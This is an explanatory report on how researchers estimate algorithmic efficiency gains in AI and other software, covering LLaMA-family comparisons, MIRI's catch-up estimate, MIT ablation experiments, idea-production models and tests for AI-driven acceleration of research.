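The formula also hides jumps because it allows only steady growth. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that they assumed a constant rate because they had too little data to fit anything else, and that it should not be read as a finding. For language models, the 2024 study estimates that the transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain (95 percent interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of average progress. When the researchers excluded all transformers, the central estimate for the pace of progress hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but it was no longer statistically significant, so these data cannot show how fast methods improved apart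 from the transformer.

The researchers also checked whether progress sped up after any year from 2016 to 2020. They found a pronounced difference only for 2017, when the transformer was introduced, but said the test was too weak to rule out smaller changes. The same test could also miss a moderate acceleration due to AI.

### Comparing models that differ only in size

One remedy is to measure the effect of computation by comparing models trained with the same methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this with three families of LLaMA models, which Meta trained in several sizes. Within a family, the data and methods stay the same, so a bigger model's advantage must come from computation.

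They first needed a score that would stay useful for years, since new models soon reach the top of most tests. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, on which each test has its own difficulty. Two models can then have comparable scores without having taken the same test. They modelled capability as

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

where k is the benefit of computation and b the quality of the methods. The LLaMA families gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, in computation.

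This result depends heavily on which model family is used. The first LLaMA models imply a 5-fold gain a year, LLaMA 2 implies 4-fold, and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20-fold. Allowing for the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. Their approach separates the effect of computation from the effect of methods within a family, but it assumes that every other company's models benefit from computation at the same rate.

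They also tested whether the pace had changed. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. However, the same procedure gave false positives in 38 percent of simulated records with no acceleration. Growing computation also raises capability, so even a real acceleration would not show that methods had started to improve faster.

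### Catching up and moving the frontier

The highest recent estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It measures how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once some model has reached it. For models from 2023 to 2025, the estimated reduction was 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the results.

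For each of a dozen levels on a public index of model capability, the method draws a line through the models that reached the level with less training computation than any earlier model that had reached it. The slopes range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Their median is 16-fold, and a weighted average of their logarithms gives 57-fold, which the post rounds to 60.

The 57-fold weighted average in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* depends heavily on one level, whose 30,000-fold slope is based on six models released within seven months of 2025. Without that level, the average falls to about 25-fold, so the median is the safer summary. MIRI expected 20-fold progress in the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

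Catching up with existing models can be much faster than progress at the frontier, where better methods improve the most capable models. A company that wants to match an existing model can train a smaller one on its outputs, a technique called distillation. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training computation. This apparent 33-fold improvement was possible only because someone had already trained the larger model. Companies that are catching up also know that the goal is achievable, and often know roughly how to reach it.

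Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires a comparison with training runs that never happened, such as an enormous one using the methods of 2012. Catch-up progress can be estimated from models' release dates, scores and training computation, but the estimates also reflect differences between companies. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computation. A line through those two models implies that the computation needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year, though the difference may only show that one company was more efficient than the other.

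Critics of MIRI's post added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. Both effects would make the fall in training computation look larger than the real saving. MIRI accepted that tuning was an important limitation.

### Figures in use in 2026

Publications from 2026 mostly repeat or combine older estimates:

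- *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study.
- *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3-fold to 60-fold, which takes in MIRI's estimate.
- The Epoch AI essay offers a best guess of about 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. This is the author's judgement and includes the training that companies add after a model has learned to predict text.
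- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 3.2-fold, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. That figure comes from the falling price of running open models at a fixed score, after an adjustment for cheaper hardware.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar halving times: 8 months from the 2024 estimate for training computation, 6 months from a guess by Anthropic head Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from the prices of open models. These figures do not necessarily confirm one another. A model can become cheaper to run without needing less computation to train, so the price figure could have been quite different.

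### Which estimates predate AI assistance

| Estimate | Period | Fixed result | Gain per year | Range | Pre-AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7-fold | none given | yes |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | image accuracy | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 | yes |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | prediction loss | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 | nearly all |
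| Ho and colleagues | to 2025 | combined test score | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | no |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | level on an index | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 | no |

The first three yearly gains follow from the halving times. MIRI's range is its forecast for the following year.

The oldest series includes EfficientNet, whose designers credited much of its performance to architecture search, in which a program automatically tries out many network designs. If the series ends in 2018, before EfficientNet, the gain is 25-fold over six years and the halving time is still about 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded networks that came from such searches.

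The language-model data run into 2023, when some researchers already had AI assistants, but one year at the end of a twelve-year trend probably makes little difference. The two later estimates cannot be used as a baseline for progress before AI tools, because researchers were using coding assistants from 2023 through 2025 and some companies were training models on text written by other models.

The difference between the 2.7-fold rate up to 2023 and the 16-fold or 60-fold rate afterwards does not establish that AI sped up its own development, because the estimates used different methods. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text, while MIRI measured test scores, included later stages of training and allowed followers to learn from leaders. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is closer in method to the 2024 study, and its range of 1-fold to 50-fold includes the 2.7-fold rate.

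## Experiments that remove one training innovation at a time

An ablation experiment measures the contribution of one innovation by comparing how much computation a model needs to reach the same loss with and without it. If the model needs 10 units of computation with the innovation and 15 without it, the innovation reduces the computation needed by a factor of 1.5. A statistical fit estimates how much computation better methods saved in total, but it can't separate the contributions of individual methods.

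Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT used this method in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to look for the sources of the estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They released the study in November 2025 and have since revised it. One of them, Neil Thompson, also helped produce the 22,000-fold estimate.

### Small gains on small models

The experiments started from a small modern transformer trained on web text. Gundlach and colleagues varied five of its components:

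- the activation function, a simple formula that the network applies to the numbers passing through it;
- the positional encoding, which marks where each word stands in the text;
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a manageable range;
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each stage of training;
- the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into adjustments.

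Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Applying normalisation before each processing step instead of after improved it by 87 percent, and a simpler normalisation formula added 9 percent. Stochastic gradient descent, an older optimiser, needed 1.67 times as much computation as the modern one, AdamW. The common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5 percent.

The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design before 2017. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can use every earlier word directly. If the individual gains had multiplied, the transformer would have needed 21.7 times less computation than the LSTM, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold. Several innovations probably address the same problem, such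 as unstable training, so each one leaves less for the next to improve.

Three other innovations were hard to test on small models, so the researchers took estimates from the literature. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, contributed at most a factor of 2. Better ways of splitting text into tokens (words or pieces of words) contributed about 1.68, and better training text at most 3. Multiplied together, these come to about 10, which brings the total to roughly 80-fold and leaves a factor of about 275 unexplained.

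### Reading the gain from two curves

The missing factor could come from innovations that save more in larger training runs. An invented example shows how such a scale-dependent improvement works. Let C be the amount of computation, and measure loss above the floor that no amount of computation can remove. Suppose the two methods have these losses:

old method: 4 / C^(1/12)

new method: 4 / C^(1/8)

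With 1,000 units of computation, the old method reaches a loss of 4 / 1,000^(1/12), or 2.25. The new method reaches the same loss with C units, where C^(1/8) = 1,000^(1/12). This gives C = 1,000^(2/3) = 100, a tenfold gain.

| Computation, old method | Loss above the floor | Computation, new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1 | none |
| 1,000 | 2.25 | 100 | 10-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 1.26 | 10,000 | 100-fold |

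The gain differs between rows because the two exponents differ, and it grows with the cube root of the computation. A company that quadruples its computation every year would therefore measure the gain growing by about 59 percent a year, even if nobody invents anything after the new method.

### From LSTMs to transformers

To look for such differences, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They tuned the learning rate for each design and subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from every loss.

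The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM at a loss of 3.4 above the floor and 29 times more efficient at a loss of 2.5, a 3.7-fold increase in the gain. The exponents in the invented example would give an increase of (3.4/2.5)^(12 − 8), or 3.4-fold, so they approximate the measured curves fairly well. Extending the curves to the computation typical of notable models in 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold.

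They also built a "retro" transformer by replacing four components with versions typical of early transformers. Its loss, and that of a transformer trained with the older optimiser, fell at almost the same rate as the modern transformer's. Of the design changes whose scaling they measured, only the move from LSTMs to transformers clearly changed that rate.

The paper describes the 77-fold gain as slightly larger than earlier estimates, citing a 60-fold gain from the 2024 statistical study. But the 2024 study puts the transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, far below the new estimate.

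### Balancing the model and its training text

The other scale-dependent change is in how researchers divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computation for a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, a rule named after their model, Chinchilla. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the mistake in the Kaplan rule partly to the small models used to derive it.

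The formulas in the paper show how much this matters for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, its figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 2.22 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 2.12 |

Under the Chinchilla rule, reaching a loss of 2.22 would take 3.7 times less computation. The same formulas give an 18-fold gain at 10²⁴ operations, but only 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ and 1.1-fold at 10¹⁸, so researchers with small budgets could hardly have noticed the problem.

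This part of the study is a calculation, not an experiment. It assumes that laboratories followed the Kaplan rule before they adopted the Chinchilla rule, though Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models, outsiders do not know which rule the laboratories used. The assumption affects how the paper divides the gain but not the total. If laboratories had always balanced model size and training data well, the factor of 3.7 would become part of the gain from transformers.

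### How much of the 22,000-fold gain this explains

| Change | Gain at 2023 computation | Number of doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, under the Kaplan rule | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| Changes treated as independent of scale | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

The gains come from the revised paper, and the doublings and shares are calculated from them. The last group includes an assumed factor of 2 for mixture of experts, which leaves a factor of only 1.3 for the group's other changes.

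The total is about a sixth of the 22,000-fold estimate, which is a reasonable match given how uncertain that estimate is. The match doesn't confirm either figure, because both are extrapolated from trends in smaller models.

The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a total gain of 6,930-fold, and its 2026 conference abstract still gives that figure. In the revision, the gain from LSTMs to Kaplan-rule transformers fell from 725-fold to 352-fold, probably in part because the largest LSTM grew from 11.2 million to 20.5 million parameters. If a larger LSTM can have that much effect, the total could easily change by another factor of two.

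### How far the evidence reaches

The fitted curves start at 10¹⁶ operations, and the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷, assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token. The LSTM's slope was therefore estimated from roughly a tenfold range of computation, and the paper extrapolates it to 100,000 times more computation.

A small error in the slope causes a large error in the gain extrapolated over that distance. If the old method's exponent in the invented example were 0.090 instead of 0.083, the extrapolated gain would fall by nearly half. The estimated loss floor adds uncertainty too, as other researchers' estimates for similar text range from 1.68 to 2.01. The choice of estimate matters most for large models, because their losses are closest to the floor.

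Anson Ho, first author on the paper that gave the 22,000-fold estimate, raises the same objection in his Epoch AI essay, calling the method "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". He still thinks the results support scale dependence. He had already found the high estimates of progress hard to believe because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs. The two models came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain every year would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient.

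Uneven tuning could also exaggerate the difference in slope. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They greatly improved one small LSTM just by turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Its loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. They gave every design the same tuning effort and found that a second layer made the LSTM worse, but there may still be better settings for large LSTMs that would reduce the transformer's advantage.

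Earlier studies disagree about whether a network's design can change the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite one that found steeper curves for transformers than for LSTMs in speech modelling, and two that found little difference in slope between designs. The direction of their own result is plausible, since the gain had already grown several-fold within the range they tested, but the 352-fold figure is much less certain.

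### Mixture of experts may also depend on scale

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a reply from August 2026, argues that the paper understates its conclusion. It cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts grows with computation. The gain is 7-fold at 10²² operations in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ operations in the other. Replacing the assumed factor of 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360-fold to about 11,800-fold, roughly half the 22,000-fold estimate.

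The two studies disagree widely, however, since the larger gain comes at a hundredth of the computation. The choice of comparison may explain part of the disagreement. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out that the full gain appears only when each design gets the amount of text that suits it, so a test that gives both designs the same number of tokens per active parameter would understate the benefit of mixture of experts.

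### Better training text

The paper's total leaves out gains from better training text, because losses on different collections of text are hard to compare. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment from September 2026, avoids this problem by scoring models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. It is the closest to a replication so far, though it does not include LSTMs.

The experiment uses one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the text collections run from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the wider web. The researchers trained all 49 combinations at one compute budget and a subset of them at budgets up to 10¹⁹ operations.

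At the largest budget, better training text reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These results support the finding that changes to the transformer since its early years have saved little at small scale, but they suggest that Gundlach and colleagues' threefold limit on gains from text is too low.

The experimenters say the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. But multiplying the separate savings in computation, 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold, gives 44-fold, while the experiment's joint rate of 1.57-fold a year amounts to only about 15-fold over six years. As in the ablations, combining the separate gains would greatly overstate progress.

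The gain from changing the training text also depends on the tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored much worse than models trained on OpenWebText, probably because the tests reward knowledge of ordinary English prose. The Pile models might have scored higher on a programming test.

The factor of 12 may not hold for large models either. The experimenters suspect that small models benefit most from carefully selected text because they can absorb less. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering helps when computation is limited but does harm when it is plentiful. The benefit of better text may therefore shrink with scale. By contrast, small tests could understate the gains from better model recipes, since many of those innovations keep very large training runs stable.

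Neither experiment measures post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. The 22,000-fold estimate excludes it too, so the omission does not make the comparison unfair, but it does limit how far these results apply to recent systems. The Epoch AI essay notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. Scale dependence cannot easily explain that improvement, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

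### A rate needs a reference method and a scale

Gundlach and colleagues point out that the same series of models can show rapid progress or none, depending on which architecture it is compared with. Suppose each model in a series of mixture-of-experts transformers is trained with more computation than the last. If mixture of experts always halves the computation needed, every model in the series is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the gain doesn't grow. In the first version of their paper, they calculated that the same models' gain over an LSTM would grow by 63 percent a year.

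The measured gain depends as much on the growth of computation as on the reference. In the invented example, fourfold growth in computation made the gain rise by 59 percent a year, and tenfold growth would make it rise by 115 percent. A surge in spending on computers could therefore look like faster progress in algorithms, even if researchers had discovered nothing new.

Holding computation fixed removes the effect of growing scale. Using figures from the first version of the paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 at the growing scale of real training runs, but only about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ operations. Almost all of the gain at constant computation came from a single jump, the move to transformers, so even the slower rate doesn't describe steady improvement over the eight years.

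| What changed | Period | Total gain | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All changes, at growing scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 3,360-fold | 109% | 11 months |
| Changes treated as independent of scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2017–2023 | 2.6-fold | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Model recipes, up to 10¹⁹ operations (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*) | 2019–2025 | 3.7-fold | 24% | 3.2 years |
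| Recipes and text together (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*) | 2019–2025 | 15-fold | 57% | 1.5 years |

The yearly gains and doubling times were calculated from the totals, except that the 15-fold total was calculated from the published yearly rate. The experiment on recipes and text covers years after 2022, so AI tools may have contributed to its most recent gains.

Apart from the large steps, changes to model design improved efficiency more slowly than the hardware baseline of 32 percent a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a higher estimate, perhaps tenfold since 2018 from improvements to the core learning algorithm, not counting the transformer. But it relies heavily on the first version of the MIT paper, so it is not independent evidence.

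If AI tools doubled the pace of small design changes, the yearly gain from model recipes would rise from 24 percent to about 54 percent. The 2024 statistical study would probably have missed a change of that size. Repeating the same ablations every year, with the scale and the reference model fixed, would be much more likely to detect it.

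## Explanations of jumps, steady growth and stalls

Grace found mostly incremental improvement, with fairly smooth curves over several years. Sherry and Thompson found that a typical textbook problem goes decades without improvement and then improves in one large step. The findings differ partly because they measured different things. Sherry and Thompson followed one problem at a time and counted only improvements in its best growth rate, which changes only when someone publishes a better algorithm. Most of Grace's curves show the performance of working programs, which programmers can improve a little at a time. The rest of the difference may come from averaging.

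### How averaging turns jumps into a smooth curve

Average progress across many problems can look gradual even if each problem improves only in jumps. Suppose there are a hundred problems, and the computation needed for each falls 10-fold about once every ten years, at random dates, and doesn't change in between. About ten problems jump in any given year, so the geometric mean of the hundred gains is 10^(10/100), or 1.26, an improvement of 26 percent. The number of jumps varies by chance, but in about three years out of four it is between 7 and 13, and the average then improves by 17 to 35 percent.

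*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* points out that progress in mixed-integer solvers looks smooth partly because the record averages over many models. Averaging can also happen within one program. Chess is a single problem, but a chess program has many parts, which developers improve separately with small patches.

The explanation fails when solution times for many problems drop suddenly at the same time. The 1998 version of CPLEX was on average about ten times faster than its predecessor across a large set of models, because the same new techniques helped with many of them. If the solution times had improved independently, such a large jump in the average would have been practically impossible.

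It also fails when a few jumps are enormous. For an optimal search tree with a thousand items, going from exponential time to n² steps cuts the work by a factor of about 10²⁹⁵. If that problem is one of a hundred and the other 99 don't change, the geometric mean still rises about 900-fold in a year.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) collects 255 measurements of the chess program Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024 and converts them into savings in computation. The savings mostly grew in small steps, with one obvious jump in 2020, when Stockfish switched to a neural network for scoring positions. These measurements show that the network caused a jump, which the yearly averages could not show.

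Erdil and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that allows for rare, very large jumps. When they used only data from before the 2020 jump, the fitted model was close to one in which large jumps practically never happen. Several years of smooth progress are therefore weak evidence that the next year will be smooth.

Jumps also occur in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined 38 trends in technologies such as ships and found substantial jumps in 20 of them. The researchers mostly picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower.

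Averaging explains why a curve is smooth, but not how steep it is. Algorithms for the hundred problems could have improved by 5 percent a year, or their progress could have slowed after a decade, and the average would still have followed a smooth curve.

### An equation for the production of ideas

Economists who study what sets the pace of research often use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil and colleagues apply it to software:

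yearly growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

A is the efficiency of the best algorithm, I is the research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the algorithm improves.

The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. If r is 0.5, doubling efficiency takes four times the effort, and when effort grows by 10 percent a year, efficiency grows by about 5 percent a year.

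Whether progress keeps its pace depends on how effort changes. If effort grows steadily, progress settles at a constant rate for any positive r. If effort stays constant, progress fades whenever β is above zero. Better algorithms can also increase effort themselves, for instance when AI systems do the research and a more efficient algorithm lets the same computers run more of them. In that case, the outcome depends on whether r is above or below 1.

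The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes when β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. In the last three rows, effort grows in proportion to efficiency.

| Case | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant effort | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 512 years |
| Feedback, r = 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 42 months |
| Feedback, r = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
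| Feedback, r = 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 3.4 months |

If the pattern in the last row continued, efficiency would become infinite in less than eight years. That is impossible, so some other limit would have to stop it.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Progress may slow because researchers find the easy ideas first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the matching fall in research productivity at about 6.8 percent a year, which halves productivity roughly every ten years. Chips kept improving at a steady pace only because the industry kept adding researchers.

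The same could be true of algorithms. A steady trend would then mean that effort grew fast enough to make up for harder problems, and a slowdown such as Gurobi's would mean that it no longer did. In AI, effort did grow. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* cites a rise in private investment in AI startups from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and suggests that growing investment was probably important for keeping up the pace of progress.

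Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns to research effort in several fields. The last column of the table follows from their central estimates.

| Field | Returns to effort (r) | Uncertainty | Effort needed to double efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 | 16-fold |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.3-fold |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.1 | 1.9-fold |
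| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.4 | 1.6-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.7 | 1.5-fold |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.9 | 1.2-fold |

The ranges for the last four fields are 90 percent intervals. Reinforcement learning means training a system by trial and error, and its efficiency is measured by how much practice the system needs.

The table suggests that software research has higher returns than research in general, but only the Stockfish estimate comes from a detailed record. Each of the last four estimates is based on a single average rate of progress and a count of authors who published on the subject. Author counts are a poor measure of effort in linear programming, where the companies that make the leading solvers keep many of their methods secret.

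The estimate for satisfiability solvers is the highest in the table and has the least evidence behind it. Erdil and colleagues assumed that the solvers had doubled in efficiency every two years, like hardware under Moore's Law, because the experiment with old and new computers found that algorithms were at least as important as hardware. That experiment did not measure a yearly rate.

The estimate also depends on the method. The simplest method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish, this gives 55 percent divided by 23 percent, or about 2.4, nearly three times the estimate from the full record. This method is reliable when efficiency and effort have both grown steadily for a long time, which was not true of Stockfish.

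Erdil and colleagues also dispute part of the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. In Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy, the number of researchers and productivity rise almost in parallel (correlation 0.974), so 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating the two exponents. A statistical test could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). The conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find therefore depends on assuming that researchers affect productivity, though the test doesn't show that they have no effect.

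### Hardware as a source of new algorithms

Hardware and software have often improved at similarly high rates, which would be a strange coincidence if neither affected the other. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggests this is because faster machines let researchers explore more complex ideas, some of which turn out to be more efficient. Researchers may also already know methods that only become worthwhile on larger machines, such as the number field sieve for factoring.

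The rates of improvement in algorithms and hardware may be less similar than they look. The median textbook algorithm family improved by 15 percent a year for inputs of a million items, less than half the hardware rate, while some solvers and neural networks improved much faster than hardware. Because the rates differ this much, they don't need a common cause.

If hardware improvements drive progress in algorithms, that progress should slow when hardware improves more slowly. Single processors have gained speed more slowly since the mid-2000s, while parallel hardware, which does many calculations at once, has kept improving. Progress in sequential algorithms should therefore have slowed since then, but progress in parallel algorithms should not have. If improvements in parallel hardware later slow too, progress in parallel algorithms should also slow.

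The textbook record doesn't fit this prediction. Improvements in sequential algorithms peaked in the 1970s and improvements in parallel algorithms in the 1980s, long before gains in processor speed slowed. Faster machines would also have done little to help Jay Kadane find his one-pass method.

Solvers fit this explanation better, since developers test each idea on thousands of models. Gurobi's gains shrank after improvements in single-processor speed had slowed, and one of the main recent advances in linear programming runs on graphics chips, which are highly parallel. But a shortage of easy ideas would explain the smaller gains just as well.

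The best evidence for a link comes from Stockfish, although Erdil and colleagues present it as evidence about effort. They measure effort by the number of tests completed each day on the project's shared testing platform. Every test uses computing time, so the measure reflects hardware as well as people. They estimate λ at 0.39, which means that doubling the number of tests makes progress about 31 percent faster. The effect is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but they warn that causation could partly run the other way, because people may run more tests when the work looks promising.

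In neural network training, some methods save more computation in larger runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate an extreme version with a formula in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T the computation used for training:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, but doubling T quadruples capability to 400. In such a field, better algorithms soon stop helping unless hardware grows too.

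Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that real research works this way. Researchers may have developed methods for large training runs because they expected training runs to grow. If runs stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that save computation in small runs. Hardware would then mainly influence which algorithms people look for, and a limit on computing power would slow progress less than the formula implies.

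The question matters because AI systems can add research effort without adding computers. Epoch AI's returns threshold assumes that thinking alone drives progress. If researchers also need large experiments, progress might not speed up even with r above 1.

### Finished problems and changing interests

Jones's equation puts no limit on improvement, so it cannot describe sorting by comparisons or any other problem whose best algorithm has reached a proven limit. In the record, such problems show the same long flat line as problems for which researchers have run out of easy ideas, and researchers can distinguish the two only with a lower bound.

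The best known upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent did not improve for twenty years. That flat line is misleading, because the later proof of a 2.25 bound shows that large improvements were possible during that time.

A stall can also mean that people have stopped trying, which appears in the equation as a fall in I. The clearest case is memory use, which most papers on new algorithms did not analyse. The move to parallel and approximate algorithms could be a cause or a result of the slowdown in exact sequential ones.

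Dates of improvements can't distinguish a fall in effort from a rise in difficulty, because both slow progress. A test would need the number of people who worked on each version of a problem in each decade. The author counts that Erdil and colleagues use cover whole fields, so they would not show a researcher moving from exact to approximate answers to the same problem.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues model what happens when AI helps improve the algorithms that make AI better. They ask how much faster new improvements arrive when efficiency rises by 1 percent, with outside inputs such as human researchers held constant. Growth speeds up if improvements arrive more than 1 percent faster, holds steady at exactly 1 percent, and fades below that. When AI does all the research, this threshold is the same as r = 1.

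While human researchers are still involved, the answer also depends on how much more research a better AI system makes possible. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, raised research effort by at least 15 percent. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its model made them four times as productive. This followed a 16-point rise on the index since early 2025, which works out at 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, but they expect the effect to grow.

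The 15 percent threshold is very uncertain. It assumes that the returns to research effort are 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The same short method overstated the returns for Stockfish nearly threefold. If it overstates them as much here, the threshold is above 40 percent.

Even if progress did pass the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, which would produce what they call growth spurts. In their example, the total cost is the sum of two components, and AI speeds up progress on only the second. The second component becomes so small that improving it further hardly changes the total, and the first becomes the bottleneck.

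In a hypothetical example, two components each use 50 units of compute. Both amounts had been falling by 20 percent a year, which is an annual efficiency gain of 25 percent. AI then makes the second component's compute use fall by 60 percent a year, while the first's keeps falling by 20 percent.

| Year | First component | Second component | Total cost | Efficiency gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
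| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25% |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 67% |
| 2 | 32 | 8 | 40 | 50% |
| 3 | 25.6 | 3.2 | 28.8 | 39% |
| 4 | 20.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 32% |
| 5 | 16.4 | 0.5 | 16.9 | 29% |

The yearly gain more than doubles at first and then falls back towards 25 percent, although AI improves the component it works on just as fast in the fifth year as in the first. The lasting benefit is that the total cost is about half what it would otherwise have been. Projecting the first year's gain forward would give a 13-fold gain over five years instead of the actual 6-fold gain.

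A low limit on possible improvement has a similar effect. If a routine already runs at half the chip's theoretical maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed. To keep overall progress fast, AI would have to improve the bottleneck too, and the record might then show a series of spurts.

The model therefore predicts uneven progress, with an early surge in the components AI can help with. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, as in designing a new type of network. A surge followed by a slowdown would not by itself show that AI was the cause, because solver progress followed the same pattern around the 1998 version of CPLEX.

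An experiment by METR gives some early support for the fading part of the pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, the task in the nanoGPT speedrun. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 per 1 percent of extra speed. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run, so a different model or a better set-up might have kept finding improvements for longer.

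## Testing the 2026 record for an acceleration due to AI

If AI has sped up the discovery of algorithms, the trends in public records of progress should have become steeper. In a note of 14 August 2026, METR looked for such a change in seven series: the nanoGPT and CIFAR-10 training contests, the Hutter Prize, Gurobi's releases, the MIPLIB library, Stockfish and the matrix multiplication exponent. METR highlighted January 2026 as a possible turning point and found no clear change of slope in any of the series.

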